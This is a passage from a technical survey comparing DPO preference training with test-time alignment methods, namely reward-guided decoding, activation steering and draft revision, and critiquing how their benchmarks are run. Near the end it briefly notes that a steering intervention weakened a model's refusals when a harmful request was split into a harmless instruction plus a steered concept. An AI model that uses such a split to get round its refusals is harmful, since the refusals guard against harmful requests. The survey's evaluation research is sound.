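Berdoz and colleagues trained DPO models from four Llama and Qwen models on a tenth of each of six preference datasets. Reward models scored Alignment-Aware Decoding above greedy decoding, best-of-2 and a form of emulated fine-tuning in every case. For two of the datasets, GPT-4 also judged the methods on prompts from the same benchmark. The table gives the win rate of Alignment-Aware Decoding over greedy decoding with the same DPO model.

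| DPO model and training data | Judged by a reward model | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 72% | 76% |
| Qwen 0.6B, Skywork | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 3B, Nectar | 98% | 76% |
| Qwen 4B, Nectar | 85% | 54% |
| Qwen 0.6B, Nectar | 84% | 44% |

Scores from the reward model and GPT-4 broadly match on Skywork. On Nectar, the gains are far larger under the reward model than under GPT-4, and for the smallest model GPT-4 even scores greedy decoding higher than the method. One would expect this if the method sometimes exploits a slightly inaccurate reward.

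The gains on stronger DPO models are more convincing. With the public OLMo 2 models and GPT-4 as the judge, Alignment-Aware Decoding had a win rate against greedy decoding of 71.5% at 7 billion parameters and 75.2% at 13 billion. Human raters preferred it 58.7% of the time for the Llama 3B model trained on Skywork. The human study's 502 judgments were split among at least four comparisons, so the standard error of that figure is probably 4 points or more.

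The method needs two forward passes per token and the exact SFT checkpoint that DPO started from. Replacing that checkpoint with an unrelated smaller model removed the benefit on Skywork. Results with PPO models were mixed. To avoid the extra computation during generation, a developer can use the method to write preferred responses and ordinary sampling to write dispreferred ones, then train on the pairs with DPO. In one experiment, this nearly closed the gap between a model trained on 10% of the preference data and one trained on all of it.

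### How well implicit rewards generalise

A reward model that guides generation has to score text the base model is writing, which may be quite different from the preference data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) measured how well DPO's implicit reward generalizes to text unlike its training data. They trained implicit and ordinary reward models on the same preference data, using three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, and tested how often each kind ranked pairs correctly.

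The ordinary reward model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset, with the ordinary model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On other datasets, the ordinary model was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst. The implicit reward also did worse when the researchers changed only the prompts, from Reddit posts to news articles, or only the responses, by having Llama 3 8B write new ones.

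A difference of a few percentage points in a reward's accuracy can matter if training or decoding uses the reward repeatedly. Lin and colleagues ran two further rounds of DPO on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, labelling new responses with either an ordinary reward model or the implicit reward. The length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward.

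Razin and colleagues found this weakness in implicit rewards when the new text was paraphrases or translations, but not when it was mathematics or code. They attribute it to a reliance on particular words. They also rule out a popular explanation, that implicit rewards do worse because the model must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They prove that an implicit reward can separate every correct response from every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ while the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

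In reward-guided decoding, ordinary reward models generalise better to new wording than token-level rewards do, but they misjudge partial responses, which token-level rewards can score with little compute. GenARM's guide probably also depends more on wording, because the reference terms missing from its loss are constants and don't affect how its token probabilities respond to training. If the guided model writes in a very different style from the preference data, it is worth checking the guide on labelled samples of that model's own responses.

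### Revising drafts from feedback

Some methods score complete drafts and ask the model to improve them. TPO turns reward scores into written criticism, which the same model uses to revise its response over several rounds. *Test-Time Alignment for Large Language Models via Textual Model Predictive Control* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposes TMPC, which generates several drafts, saves their highest-scoring parts and asks the model to write new drafts that build on them. A part can be a sentence of a translation, a group of sentences or, for code, a fix that makes a failing test pass. Three rounds of three drafts plus the initial response make ten generations.

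Their experiments give a strong reason to avoid token-level guidance for long outputs. On paragraphs translated from Chinese to English, Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.4 without guidance, 64.0 with ARGS, 61.2 with GenARM and 94.6 with TMPC. About a third of the sentences in the ARGS and GenARM translations had no match between source and translation, compared with a tenth for the unguided model. Weaker guidance might have done less damage, as it did when Xu and colleagues reduced the strength of ARGS. TMPC solved 61% of short Python problems, against 48% for TPO after four rounds. TMPC's translations improved for three rounds of revision and then became slightly worse.

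## Steering a model's internal activations instead of its weights

Activation steering, like reward-guided decoding, leaves the model's weights frozen. It changes the computation that produces the token probabilities, whereas reward-guided decoding changes how a program picks tokens after the model has computed those probabilities.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers (32 in Llama 3.1 8B). Between layers, it represents the token as a vector (4,096 numbers in the same model), and each layer adds its output to that vector. These vectors are the model's activations. The model predicts the next token from the last one, the hidden state.

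### Vectors built from contrasting examples

The simplest method, contrastive activation addition (CAA), needs no training. A developer runs the model on pairs of texts, one showing the wanted behaviour and the other its opposite. The developer then averages the difference between their activations at one layer. During generation, the program adds a multiple of this average to the activation $h$ at that layer:

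$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\big), \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. Averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces noise, according to *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024). But it helps only if the pairs differ in the same way. Suppose three pairs have differences of (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0). The average is (3, 0) because the incidental differences in the second coordinate cancel. If the differences are instead (3, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), the average is only (0.33, 0), which points the wrong way for two of the three pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) links such disagreement to vectors that steer poorly.

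A fixed vector also adds the same shift regardless of the text. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works* that this amounts to changing a layer's bias, the constant it adds to its output. LoRA instead adds $BAh$, which depends on the current activation $h$. The vector also has fewer adjustable numbers, 4,096 compared with LoRA's 131,072 in the earlier rank-16 example.

Researchers varied the strength of steering vectors, LoRA updates and ordinary weight updates in two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. With all three methods, stronger interventions increased the model's preference for the target concept until the effect leveled off. The model's ability to give a coherent, relevant answer was highest with almost no intervention and declined as the intervention grew stronger. Steering therefore does not avoid the side effects of fine-tuning.

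### Vectors trained on preference pairs

BiPO, the method proposed in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, learns the vector with a version of the DPO loss. Write $\pi_{dv}$ for the frozen model with $dv$ added at one layer, where $d$ is randomly 1 or −1 at each training step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BiPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(d\beta\log\frac{\pi_{dv}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)} - d\beta\log\frac{\pi_{dv}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

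With $d = 1$, this is the DPO loss with the vector as the only trainable part and the unsteered model as the reference. With $d = -1$, training subtracts the vector, and the loss falls as the dispreferred response becomes relatively more likely. Using both values trains one vector to steer the behaviour in either direction. The loss still depends only on a difference between two log-ratios, so it doesn't rule out likelihood displacement.

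Training a vector saves less computation than its small size suggests, because gradients must still pass back through every layer above it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) trained BiPO vectors on eight H200 GPUs with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the rate Tülu 3 used for full DPO on its 8-billion-parameter model.

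RePS is a related method whose preference loss has no reference terms. YaPO keeps BiPO's loss but learns the vector in the space of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, argue that this separates traits that an ordinary vector mixes together. They tested Gemma 2 2B on multiple-choice questions about everyday customs in countries that share a language. For the three Portuguese-speaking countries, average accuracy on questions that named the country was:

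| No steering | CAA | BiPO | YaPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26.2% | 42.8% | 31.2% | 44.0% |

On these questions, BiPO's training gave a worse vector than simple averaging, and YaPO's lead over CAA was small. But the ranking depends on the task. On AxBench, which tests whether a model can work a given concept into its answers, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports scores 75–151% higher than mean-difference vectors. A DPO model that beats CAA therefore may not beat the best available steering method.

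### Controllers that compute an edit for each input

RE-Control adjusts the activations differently for every text. It trains a small network $V$ to predict, from the model's current state $s$, the reward that the finished response will earn. At each token, the program repeatedly moves an edit $u$ in the direction that raises the prediction:

$$u^{(k+1)} = u^{(k)} + \eta\,\nabla_s V\big(s + u^{(k)}\big)$$

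RE-Control trains $V$ only on individual reward scores. *Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) adds a Bradley–Terry loss, which pushes the value of the preferred response above that of the dispreferred one. It also penalises any gap between the value of a generated response and that of the preferred response, to limit over-optimisation. Both methods take 100 gradient steps per token through the small network.

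They compared both controllers with DPO models trained with LoRA, using 1,000 prompts from each of two datasets. One of them, SHP, contains preferences between Reddit comments. The table gives win rates against the preferred human responses, as judged by Llama 3.3 70B, a DeepSeek-R1 model and GPT-5.1, in that order.

| Data and model | DPO | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna 7B | 71.8 / 70.7 / 56.3 | 66.8 / 66.7 / 53.5 | 73.5 / 70.0 / 53.7 |
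| SHP, Hermes 3 8B | 83.5 / 79.1 / 65.8 | 79.8 / 74.8 / 60.9 | 80.4 / 76.4 / 61.4 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna 7B | 85.1 / 89.0 / 81.2 | 81.9 / 85.4 / 73.3 | 82.9 / 85.6 / 74.6 |
| HH-RLHF, Hermes 3 8B | 86.8 / 78.7 / 75.8 | 85.5 / 84.0 / 73.1 | 85.7 / 84.3 / 73.6 |

DPO beat Pref-CTRL in ten of the twelve comparisons. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, DPO won all four comparisons by 2.2 to 6.6 points, while Pref-CTRL led RE-Control by at most 1.3 points. Pref-CTRL had the higher average reward on HH-RLHF, but the reward model used for scoring was also used to produce the training targets for Pref-CTRL's controller.

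In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimise a separate vector for each position in the response to a single prompt, adding it just before the output layer. They note that even the best such vectors generally can't produce the optimal distribution for the KL-penalised objective. One reason is that the ideal adjustment at each position depends on the tokens the model has already sampled, but the vector for that position doesn't change with them.

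### How far DPO itself acts like steering

The case for seeing DPO as a form of steering starts with a single token. As in the earlier example with "No" and "Never", the softmax denominator cancels when two responses differ only in the next token. With $e_w$ and $e_l$ as the two tokens' output vectors, this leaves

$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi(y_l\mid x) = \langle h(x),\, e_w - e_l\rangle$$

The preference gap is linear in the final hidden state. If training keeps the output vectors $e_w$ and $e_l$ fixed and moves the hidden state by $\Delta h$, the DPO margin is $\beta\langle\Delta h,\ e_w - e_l\rangle$. Moving the hidden state along $e_w - e_l$, as adding a steering vector does, raises this margin most efficiently.

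*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) presents this argument, which comes from earlier work, and explains its limits. The direction $e_w - e_l$ depends on the pair of tokens, so the identity alone doesn't give one direction for a whole dataset. Getting one requires a further approximation that is valid only for small changes. For full responses, the identity holds exactly only at the first token where the two differ. After that, the model predicts each response's tokens from different text, so the hidden states differ and the softmax denominators, which aren't linear, no longer cancel.

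Jafari and colleagues also measured how well a single direction describes the change that training makes to a model. They used DPO to train low-rank updates to a model's attention layers, then compared the average shift in its activations with the CAA vector for the same concept. Across 150 concepts and six models, the two matched best for changes that affect the whole text, such as switching language or output format. The match was weaker for concepts such as how to frame an argument, where the right change depends on the context. These results suggest that DPO resembles steering most when the desired behaviour is uniform, though a weak match with the CAA vector doesn't rule out that some other fixed vector would describe the change well.

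### Inside models that DPO made less toxic

Researchers have looked for such shifts in models trained to write less toxic text. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) attributed DPO's effect to a few "toxic" neurons that became less active. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how active the neuron is.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* on four models of 355 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model with DPO on 24,576 pairs, then copied the activity of selected neurons from the trained model into the original. Copying the activity of the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity reproduced only 2.5–24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from tiny shifts throughout the network. Just over half of all neurons moved the model away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity,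 leaving a modest net reduction.

The researchers then compared DPO with two interventions on the original model. The first subtracts a fixed toxicity vector at the last layer. The second changes the activity of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in whichever direction reduces toxicity. In the table, lower is better for toxicity and log perplexity, and higher is better for F1, which measures word overlap with Wikipedia sentences.

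| Intervention | Llama 3.1 8B: toxicity / log perplexity / F1 | Mistral 7B: toxicity / log perplexity / F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 / 1.94 / 0.225 | 0.507 / 1.76 / 0.221 |
| Fixed vector | 0.335 / 2.72 / 0.187 | 0.350 / 2.23 / 0.220 |
| DPO | 0.241 / 2.69 / 0.221 | 0.191 / 2.01 / 0.223 |
| Small changes to many neurons | 0.241 / 1.96 / 0.196 | 0.125 / 1.77 / 0.202 |

In all four models, the fixed vector removed less toxicity than DPO did. The small changes matched or beat DPO on toxicity and perplexity but had lower F1 scores. These results support the view that DPO works by shifting activations. However, the shifts are spread over many neurons and layers, and one vector at the last layer approximates them poorly.

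A related method, ProFS, edits the weights once instead of steering during generation. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) find the main directions of the activation differences between paired toxic and non-toxic texts, then remove those directions from the weights. They argue from a simplified model that this resembles a single DPO step with less noise. ProFS needs far fewer pairs than DPO and tolerates wrong labels better. This tolerance is expected, because swapping a pair's labels only reverses the sign of its difference and leaves the main directions nearly unchanged, whereas in CAA a swapped pair cancels a correct one.

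### Direct comparisons with DPO

Researchers usually compare steering methods with one another or with prompting, and seldom with fine-tuning, as Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) note in *From Weights to Activations*. The few comparisons with fine-tuning give mixed results, and most use a weak DPO baseline.

In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.1 8B Instruct express emotions such as anger and joy. GPT-4o judged whether the model's open-ended answers showed the intended emotion and rated their fluency and coherence out of 5.

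| Method | Intended emotion | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | 87.3% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Mean-difference vector, layers 16 and 17 | 74.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Stronger vector from a classifier, all layers | 92.4% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| SFT | 73.5% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| DPO | 57.8% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

Adding the vector at two middle layers produced clearly more emotion than DPO at the same coherence. However, the DPO model was trained for only 128 steps and on a different dataset. Prompting produced more emotion than either, with better text, but gave less control over intensity. Injecting a vector into every layer produced the most emotion but made the answers nearly unreadable. The emotions also had unintended effects. Joy, for example, made models less careful about privacy and more likely to accept false claims.

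*From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to make three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters give less weight to a given value, such as security or achievement. It measured whether the models' verdicts on Reddit users' personal conflicts moved in the expected direction. SFT on survey ratings moved the measure by 5.1 to 18.5 points. DPO on pairs of statements for and against the value moved it by only −3.6 to 1.1 points, and CAA vectors from similar pairs moved it by −0.8 to 1.2. This suggests that preferences between short statements about values carry over poorly to judgments about real situations. It doesn't show that steering can substitute for DPO, since neither method worked.

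*Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) makes the strongest claim for steering. Its method, PaLRS, builds a mean-difference vector from 100 preference pairs and rescales it to the length of a typical activation. On five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, PaLRS raised scores on school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval). Llama 3.1 8B improved from 72% to 82% in mathematics, and building its vector took 25 seconds, compared with 2,444 seconds for DPO. PaLRS matched or beat DPO and SimPO in every case, even when those methods used up to 10,000 pairs.

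These gains are too uncertain to justify replacing DPO. La Cava and Tagarelli used shortened versions of the benchmarks and reported the best setting for each model. PaLRS raised Mistral 7B's mathematics score from 45% to 53%, which they reported as a 29% lead over preference training. Preference training must therefore have lowered Mistral's score below the original 45%, which made PaLRS's lead larger. Side effects on five other benchmarks were mostly small, and the worst was an average drop of about 3% for Llama 3B with the mathematics vector. At a steering strength of 1.0, every model showed signs of oversteering.

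### Stress tests

A developer who deploys a vector has to pick one strength and keep it. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of building vectors under this constraint, using multiple-choice questions across six models and eight behaviours. They chose each method's strength on separate data, then measured control, general ability and robustness to prompt changes.

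Control was unreliable even with ordinary prompts. On questions about hallucination, CAA raised the accuracy of Llama 2 7B Chat from 58% to 84%, but left the 13-billion-parameter version at 58%. Vectors built with principal component analysis, another way of extracting a direction from the same kind of data, lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 28%. They also tended to reduce general ability, whereas CAA often barely changed it in the Llama models.

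Adding a role to the prompt weakened some vectors further. For the smaller Llama model, CAA had raised a probability-based measure of control from 0.59 to 0.78, and the role prompt cut it to 0.67, erasing more than half of the gain. Some of that drop may come from the role prompt's effect on the model itself. The benchmark shows that a good result on clean prompts isn't enough to trust a vector, but it compares only steering methods, so it doesn't show that DPO would hold up better.

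### When steering can replace DPO

Steering is a credible substitute for DPO when the goal is to change one trait throughout a response, such as its emotional tone or language, especially if the trait's strength needs to vary. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* used steering to vary how strongly chatbots sought a relationship with the people using them. DPO would need a separate run for each level, or a LoRA adapter that the developer scales afterwards. Steering also suits temporary changes and projects with only about a hundred pairs. Prompting is worth trying first because it did better in the emotion study and needs no access to the model's internals.

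DPO remains the safer choice for improving a general assistant. A good reply depends on what the user asked, but a fixed vector shifts the model's activations the same way for every reply. Controllers can adapt the shift to the text, but one of them, Pref-CTRL, still usually lost to a LoRA-trained DPO model. It is still unclear which method is better for mathematics and code, because the PaLRS results need repeating on full benchmarks against a DPO run that improves the model.

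Steering alone is also a poor way to make a model refuse harmful requests. Vectors can lose much of their effect when the prompt changes. Jafari and colleagues also found that their own trained intervention could weaken refusals when they split a harmful request into a harmless instruction and a risky concept to steer towards. A developer who still wants to use a vector can first check how well each pair's difference agrees with the average. The developer then needs to test the vector at its final strength, with role prompts and unusual formats, on both the target behaviour and the abilities the model must keep.

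## Comparing a test-time method fairly with DPO

Several papers on reward-guided decoding report that their methods match or beat DPO. Much of the evidence comes from one small test on a 2023 model, usually against a DPO baseline from a single training run. The test identifies methods that clearly lose to DPO, but it isn't enough to show that a method beats DPO, because the result also depends on how well the researchers trained the DPO model and on the number of prompts judged.

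### The common test

Khanov and colleagues designed the test for ARGS, and later papers reused it. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B for one epoch on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, and the decoding methods use this SFT model as their frozen base. Each method generates responses of at most 128 new tokens to 300 random prompts from the HH-RLHF test set. GPT-4 scores two methods' responses to the same prompt, presented in random order, from 1 to 10 for qualities such as helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy and detail, and the response with the higher score wins.

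The ARGS paper compared its method with DPO only in a separate experiment, using a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model and preferences between Reddit comments. ARGS earned an average reward of 5.98 and DPO 5.65, but the reward model that scored the outputs also guided ARGS. The DPO training run may also have gone wrong, because the model's output was very repetitive. Its diversity score, which multiplies the shares of distinct two-, three- and four-token sequences, was 0.096, against 0.322 for ARGS. If the three shares were equal, fewer than half of the DPO model's sequences of each length would be distinct.

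Xu and colleagues added DPO to the 300-prompt test when they introduced GenARM. They trained GenARM's guide and the DPO model from the same SFT model on the same preference pairs, using LoRA for one epoch each. In the table, the score against DPO counts a tie as half a win, and the time is for generating 128 tokens on one RTX A6000 GPU.

| Method | Wins against DPO | Ties | Losses | Score | Time |
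|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGS | 24.4% | 4.9% | 70.7% | 26.9% | 7.7 s |
| Transfer-Q | 31.0% | 5.4% | 63.6% | 33.7% | 130.5 s |
| CARDS | 37.9% | 8.1% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 87.1 s |
| GenARM | 48.0% | 6.9% | 45.1% | 51.4% | 7.3 s |

ARGS beat DPO in an earlier comparison scored by ARGS's own reward model, but lost heavily in a later one judged by GPT-4. The two comparisons also used different base models and datasets, so the change of judge may not explain the whole reversal.

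Xu and colleagues didn't time the DPO model, but it should use about half as much computation per token as GenARM, which runs an equally large guide model alongside the base model.

### LLMdoctor

In January 2026, *LLMdoctor* reported a score of 61.0% against DPO in a version of this test with GPT-4o as the judge. During generation, the method combines the token probabilities of the frozen model (the "patient") and the guide (the "doctor") almost exactly as GenARM does, raising the doctor's to the power 0.8. The main difference from GenARM is how the doctor is trained.

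LLMdoctor starts by estimating which tokens in a preference pair matter. It gives the patient two different instructions. One asks for helpful, thorough answers, and the other describes a "LazyBot" that loses points for giving examples or explanations. For each token of an existing response, the method computes the gap between the token's log-probabilities under the two instructions:

$$\Delta_t = \big|\log\pi^{\mathrm{pos}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log\pi^{\mathrm{neg}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big|, \qquad S_t = \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta_t}{\tau\,\bar\Delta}\right)$$

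Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap in the response and $\tau = 0.5$. A token with $S_t$ above 0.5 gets a reward of $S_t$ in a preferred response and $-S_t$ in a dispreferred one, and all other tokens get zero. With these settings, a token passes if its gap exceeds about 27% of the average, so the filter removes only tokens that score almost the same under the two instructions. The instructions differ mainly in effort, so the gaps may be a poor guide to which tokens make an answer safe.

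The doctor then trains on these rewards. Every prefix $s$ of a response has a value $F(s)$, which combines the token rewards so far with a learned estimate. For every stretch of text from a prefix $s_m$ to a longer prefix $s_n$, training minimises

$$\left(\log\frac{F(s_n)}{F(s_m)} - \sum_{k=m}^{n-1}\log\hat\pi(y_{k+1}\mid s_k)\right)^2$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the doctor. This gives the doctor a training signal for every stretch of a response, whereas GenARM's guide learns only from comparisons of whole responses. A further loss term trains the learned estimate to rank better next tokens above worse ones.

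LLMdoctor scored 62.1% in a direct comparison with GenARM. When the researchers replaced its token rewards and training method with a conventional approach, its score against DPO fell to 52.8%, close to GenARM's. This supports their claim that LLMdoctor's advantage over GenARM came from the new training.

### What 300 prompts can show

A different random sample of 300 prompts would have given a somewhat different score. If a method wins a share $w$ of $n$ comparisons, ties a share $t$ and has a score of $m = w + t/2$, the standard error is

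$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w + t/4 - m^2}{n}}$$

GenARM's standard error is 2.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 5.5 points either way, so its true score against DPO could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 57%. The result is a tie, though the data rule out a large gap in either direction. CARDS has a range of 37–47%, so it lost to DPO. LLMdoctor's range is 56–66%, so it clearly beat this particular DPO model.

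Xu and colleagues report much smaller errors, such as 51.44 ± 0.35, without defining them. These errors match what judging the same answers three times would give. For example, they report that ARGS won 24.44 ± 0.19% of its comparisons with DPO, and counts of 73, 73 and 74 wins out of 300 have that mean and standard deviation. The errors therefore seem to measure how consistently GPT-4 judges the same answers, and leave out the much larger uncertainty from the choice of prompts. LLMdoctor's reported error of 0.30 points is also far too small to include that uncertainty.

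The LLMdoctor paper also reports scores against DPO for the four older methods: 26.2% for ARGS, 33.4% for Transfer-Q, 41.6% for CARDS and 52.3% for GenARM. All four are within 0.9 points of the earlier results, despite the change of judge. Fresh samples of 300 prompts would usually produce differences of several points. The two papers therefore probably share prompts or answers, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the results would hold up in an independent test.

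### The DPO baseline

Xu and colleagues report one DPO run on HH-RLHF, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and $\beta = 0.1$. They describe no search over learning rates, values of $\beta$ or checkpoints in the paper or its appendices. The learning rate is a hundred times the usual starting point for LoRA given earlier. Some LoRA runs tolerate high rates, but DPO is sensitive enough that one untested setting can't show how well it can perform.

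DPO almost certainly improved on the SFT model it started from, because ARGS tied with or beat greedy decoding from that SFT model on 64% of prompts, and the DPO model easily beat ARGS. But the DPO model could still have been well below its best, because DPO on this dataset can peak early and this run lasted a full epoch.

It is harder to tell which DPO model LLMdoctor beat. One passage in the appendix gives the DPO run as one epoch at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, but a list of settings for all the baselines gives three epochs at 5 × 10⁻⁶. The paper says the baseline settings came from the original papers or from tuning on held-out training data, but it doesn't say which was the case for DPO.

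LLMdoctor received more tuning than DPO. The researchers tried several guidance strengths and several thresholds for the token rewards, scoring each against DPO on the HH-RLHF test set. The reported 61.0% is the highest score from both searches. Like choosing the best checkpoint, reporting the highest score inflates the result, by about 4 points for ten equally good settings with independent errors. The real bias is probably smaller because the settings share the same prompts and DPO answers. Even after a 4-point correction, LLMdoctor would still lead with 57%, but a better DPO run could remove the rest of the lead.

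Unequal tuning can also affect tests with several preferences. Xu and colleagues compared GenARM with "rewarded soups", which trains one DPO model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then averages their weights. GenARM achieved better trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness. But the soup could only mix its two models in proportions between 0 and 1, while GenARM could raise the harmlessness guide's probabilities to the fifth power. Some of GenARM's advantage may come from this wider range.

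### An old model and short answers

Developers can learn little from the common test about how these methods would work with a current model. LLaMA 7B had learned to chat only by imitating HH-RLHF responses, so even a crude preference signal could improve it a lot. The chat models developers download now have usually had extensive preference training already, so a new method has less room to improve them and can more easily damage what they learned.

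The 128-token limit also favours methods that choose one token at a time, because their errors have few tokens over which to build up. It may also hurt DPO, which tends to lengthen answers and so could hit the limit more often and stop mid-sentence. The GPT-4 instructions from the ARGS paper don't mention cut-off answers, though Wang and colleagues later added a line telling the judge not to penalise them. The GenARM comparison doesn't report answer lengths, so readers can't tell which method the limit hurt more. LLMdoctor's general settings list a limit of 512 tokens, which would reduce the problem if it applied to this test.

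When papers share a protocol, their results are easier to compare, but they also share its weaknesses. If GPT-4 rates a certain style higher on HH-RLHF prompts, a method that produces this style will win in many papers that use the protocol. Agreement between such papers is much weaker evidence than agreement between tests with different models, prompts and judges.

### Small guides for large models

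The practical case for guidance is stronger when the frozen model is too large for a developer to fine-tune. To test this, Xu and colleagues trained one 7-billion-parameter guide on UltraFeedback and used it with the Tülu 2 SFT models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They compared the results with the DPO models that the Tülu 2 developers had trained on a version of the same dataset and released. These are more credible baselines than the single LoRA run on HH-RLHF.

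Each model answered the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, and the judge compared its answers with those of the 7-billion-parameter SFT model. GenARM beat DPO at 7 billion parameters and nearly matched it at 13 billion. At 70 billion, it recovered more than 70% of DPO's improvement over the SFT model. For example, if the SFT model's win rate were 60% and DPO's were 80%, a 70% recovery would mean a win rate of 74%.

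The results changed when the methods were compared against GPT-4's answers instead of the small SFT model's. At 70 billion parameters, GenARM then recovered about 60% of the gap in length-controlled win rate and 50% in raw win rate. Best-of-16 with a 7-billion-parameter reward model even beat the 70-billion-parameter DPO model in length-controlled win rate. Xu and colleagues attribute this to best-of-16's much shorter answers, which the length correction favours. In direct comparisons, however, GenARM beat best-of-16 at every size, a disagreement that would not have shown up in a single length-controlled score against one opponent.

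LLMdoctor repeated the experiment with its own 7-billion-parameter doctor and claims to surpass DPO at every size. With the 70-billion-parameter model, its length-controlled win rate was 82.5%, against 82.0% for DPO. This is a tie, because the difference is about four prompts out of 805 and each rate has a 95% margin of error of roughly 2.7 points. Under Bradley–Terry, the two rates would imply that LLMdoctor wins a direct comparison with DPO about 51% of the time.

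The tie is still impressive because it required no updates to the large model. It is also relevant to LLMdoctor's theoretical concern that a small guide in GenARM will limit a large model. LLMdoctor proves that as guidance becomes infinitely strong, the output contains only tokens to which the guide assigns the highest probability. But LLMdoctor combines the two models' probabilities by the same kind of rule, so the proof also applies to its own doctor model. At moderate strength, the large model still influences every token.

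Researchers often skip the DPO baseline for large models because training it takes so much compute. In their UniARM experiments, Xie and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter guide with a 65-billion-parameter model and left out methods that required training the large model. They showed that UniARM improved on earlier guides, but did not compare it with preference training at that size. They could have trained a baseline using LoRA on a compressed copy of the model, which takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning.

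### TPO and TMPC on newer models

Methods that revise whole drafts have done better against DPO than token-level guidance has. In *Test-time Preference Optimization*, Li, Hu and colleagues applied TPO to a Llama 3.1 model trained with SFT but not on preferences. With 20 drafts per round and five rounds of revision, the model beat both a DPO model and the official Instruct model. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 77.5%, and it solved 71.8% of MATH-500 problems.

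TPO also improved models that had already gone through preference training. A developer can therefore use both methods, and a fair test should include DPO and TPO together. A comparison of TPO with DPO alone is hard to interpret because TPO uses a separate reward model in every round. Unless that reward model or an equally good one labeled the DPO pairs, TPO used better information about which answers people prefer.

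Wang and colleagues compared TMPC with several trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To build preference pairs for the translation task, they had three models translate the same Chinese paragraphs, then used an automatic metric to pick the best and worst translation of each. They scored the final results with a different metric. The table gives scores for translation from Chinese, where higher is better.

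| Method | To English | To Russian | To German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 |
| SFT on preferred translations | 93.5 | 89.1 | 93.5 |
| DPO | 90.2 | 82.2 | 93.5 |
| GenARM | 61.2 | 55.7 | 61.0 |
| Best-of-60 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 82.7 |
| TPO | 88.8 | 92.6 | 87.7 |
| TMPC | 94.6 | 91.5 | 91.7 |

TMPC beat DPO in two of the three languages and lost in German. GenARM, which had tied with DPO on short chat answers, did far worse than DPO in all three languages. The implementation may have contributed to the gap, but we can't assume that a result on 128-token answers holds for whole paragraphs.

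SFT was the stronger of the trained baselines. It matched or beat DPO in every language, and DPO made the model worse at Russian. GPT-4o had written most of the preferred translations, so SFT could improve the model by teaching it to imitate a better translator. TMPC beat SFT by only 1.1 points in English and 2.4 in Russian, and trailed it by 1.7 in German. Comparing TMPC only with DPO would therefore overstate the advantage of not changing the model's weights.

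The DPO baseline again used one setting, LoRA with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and $\beta = 0.1$. The comparison on long chat answers, where GPT-4 preferred TMPC to DPO, used the same setting. That DPO run trained on 6,000 pairs in batches of 16, or about 375 updates, so it may have stopped before the model had learned much.

TMPC took 108 seconds to generate each long answer, while the original model took 8 seconds. A DPO model of the same size would take about as long as the original. GenARM took 16 seconds, but it ran on a faster GPU than the other methods, so its real slowdown was more than twofold.

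### When guidance stops saving compute

Whether guidance saves computation overall depends on how much text the model will produce. By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token, and a forward pass takes 2.

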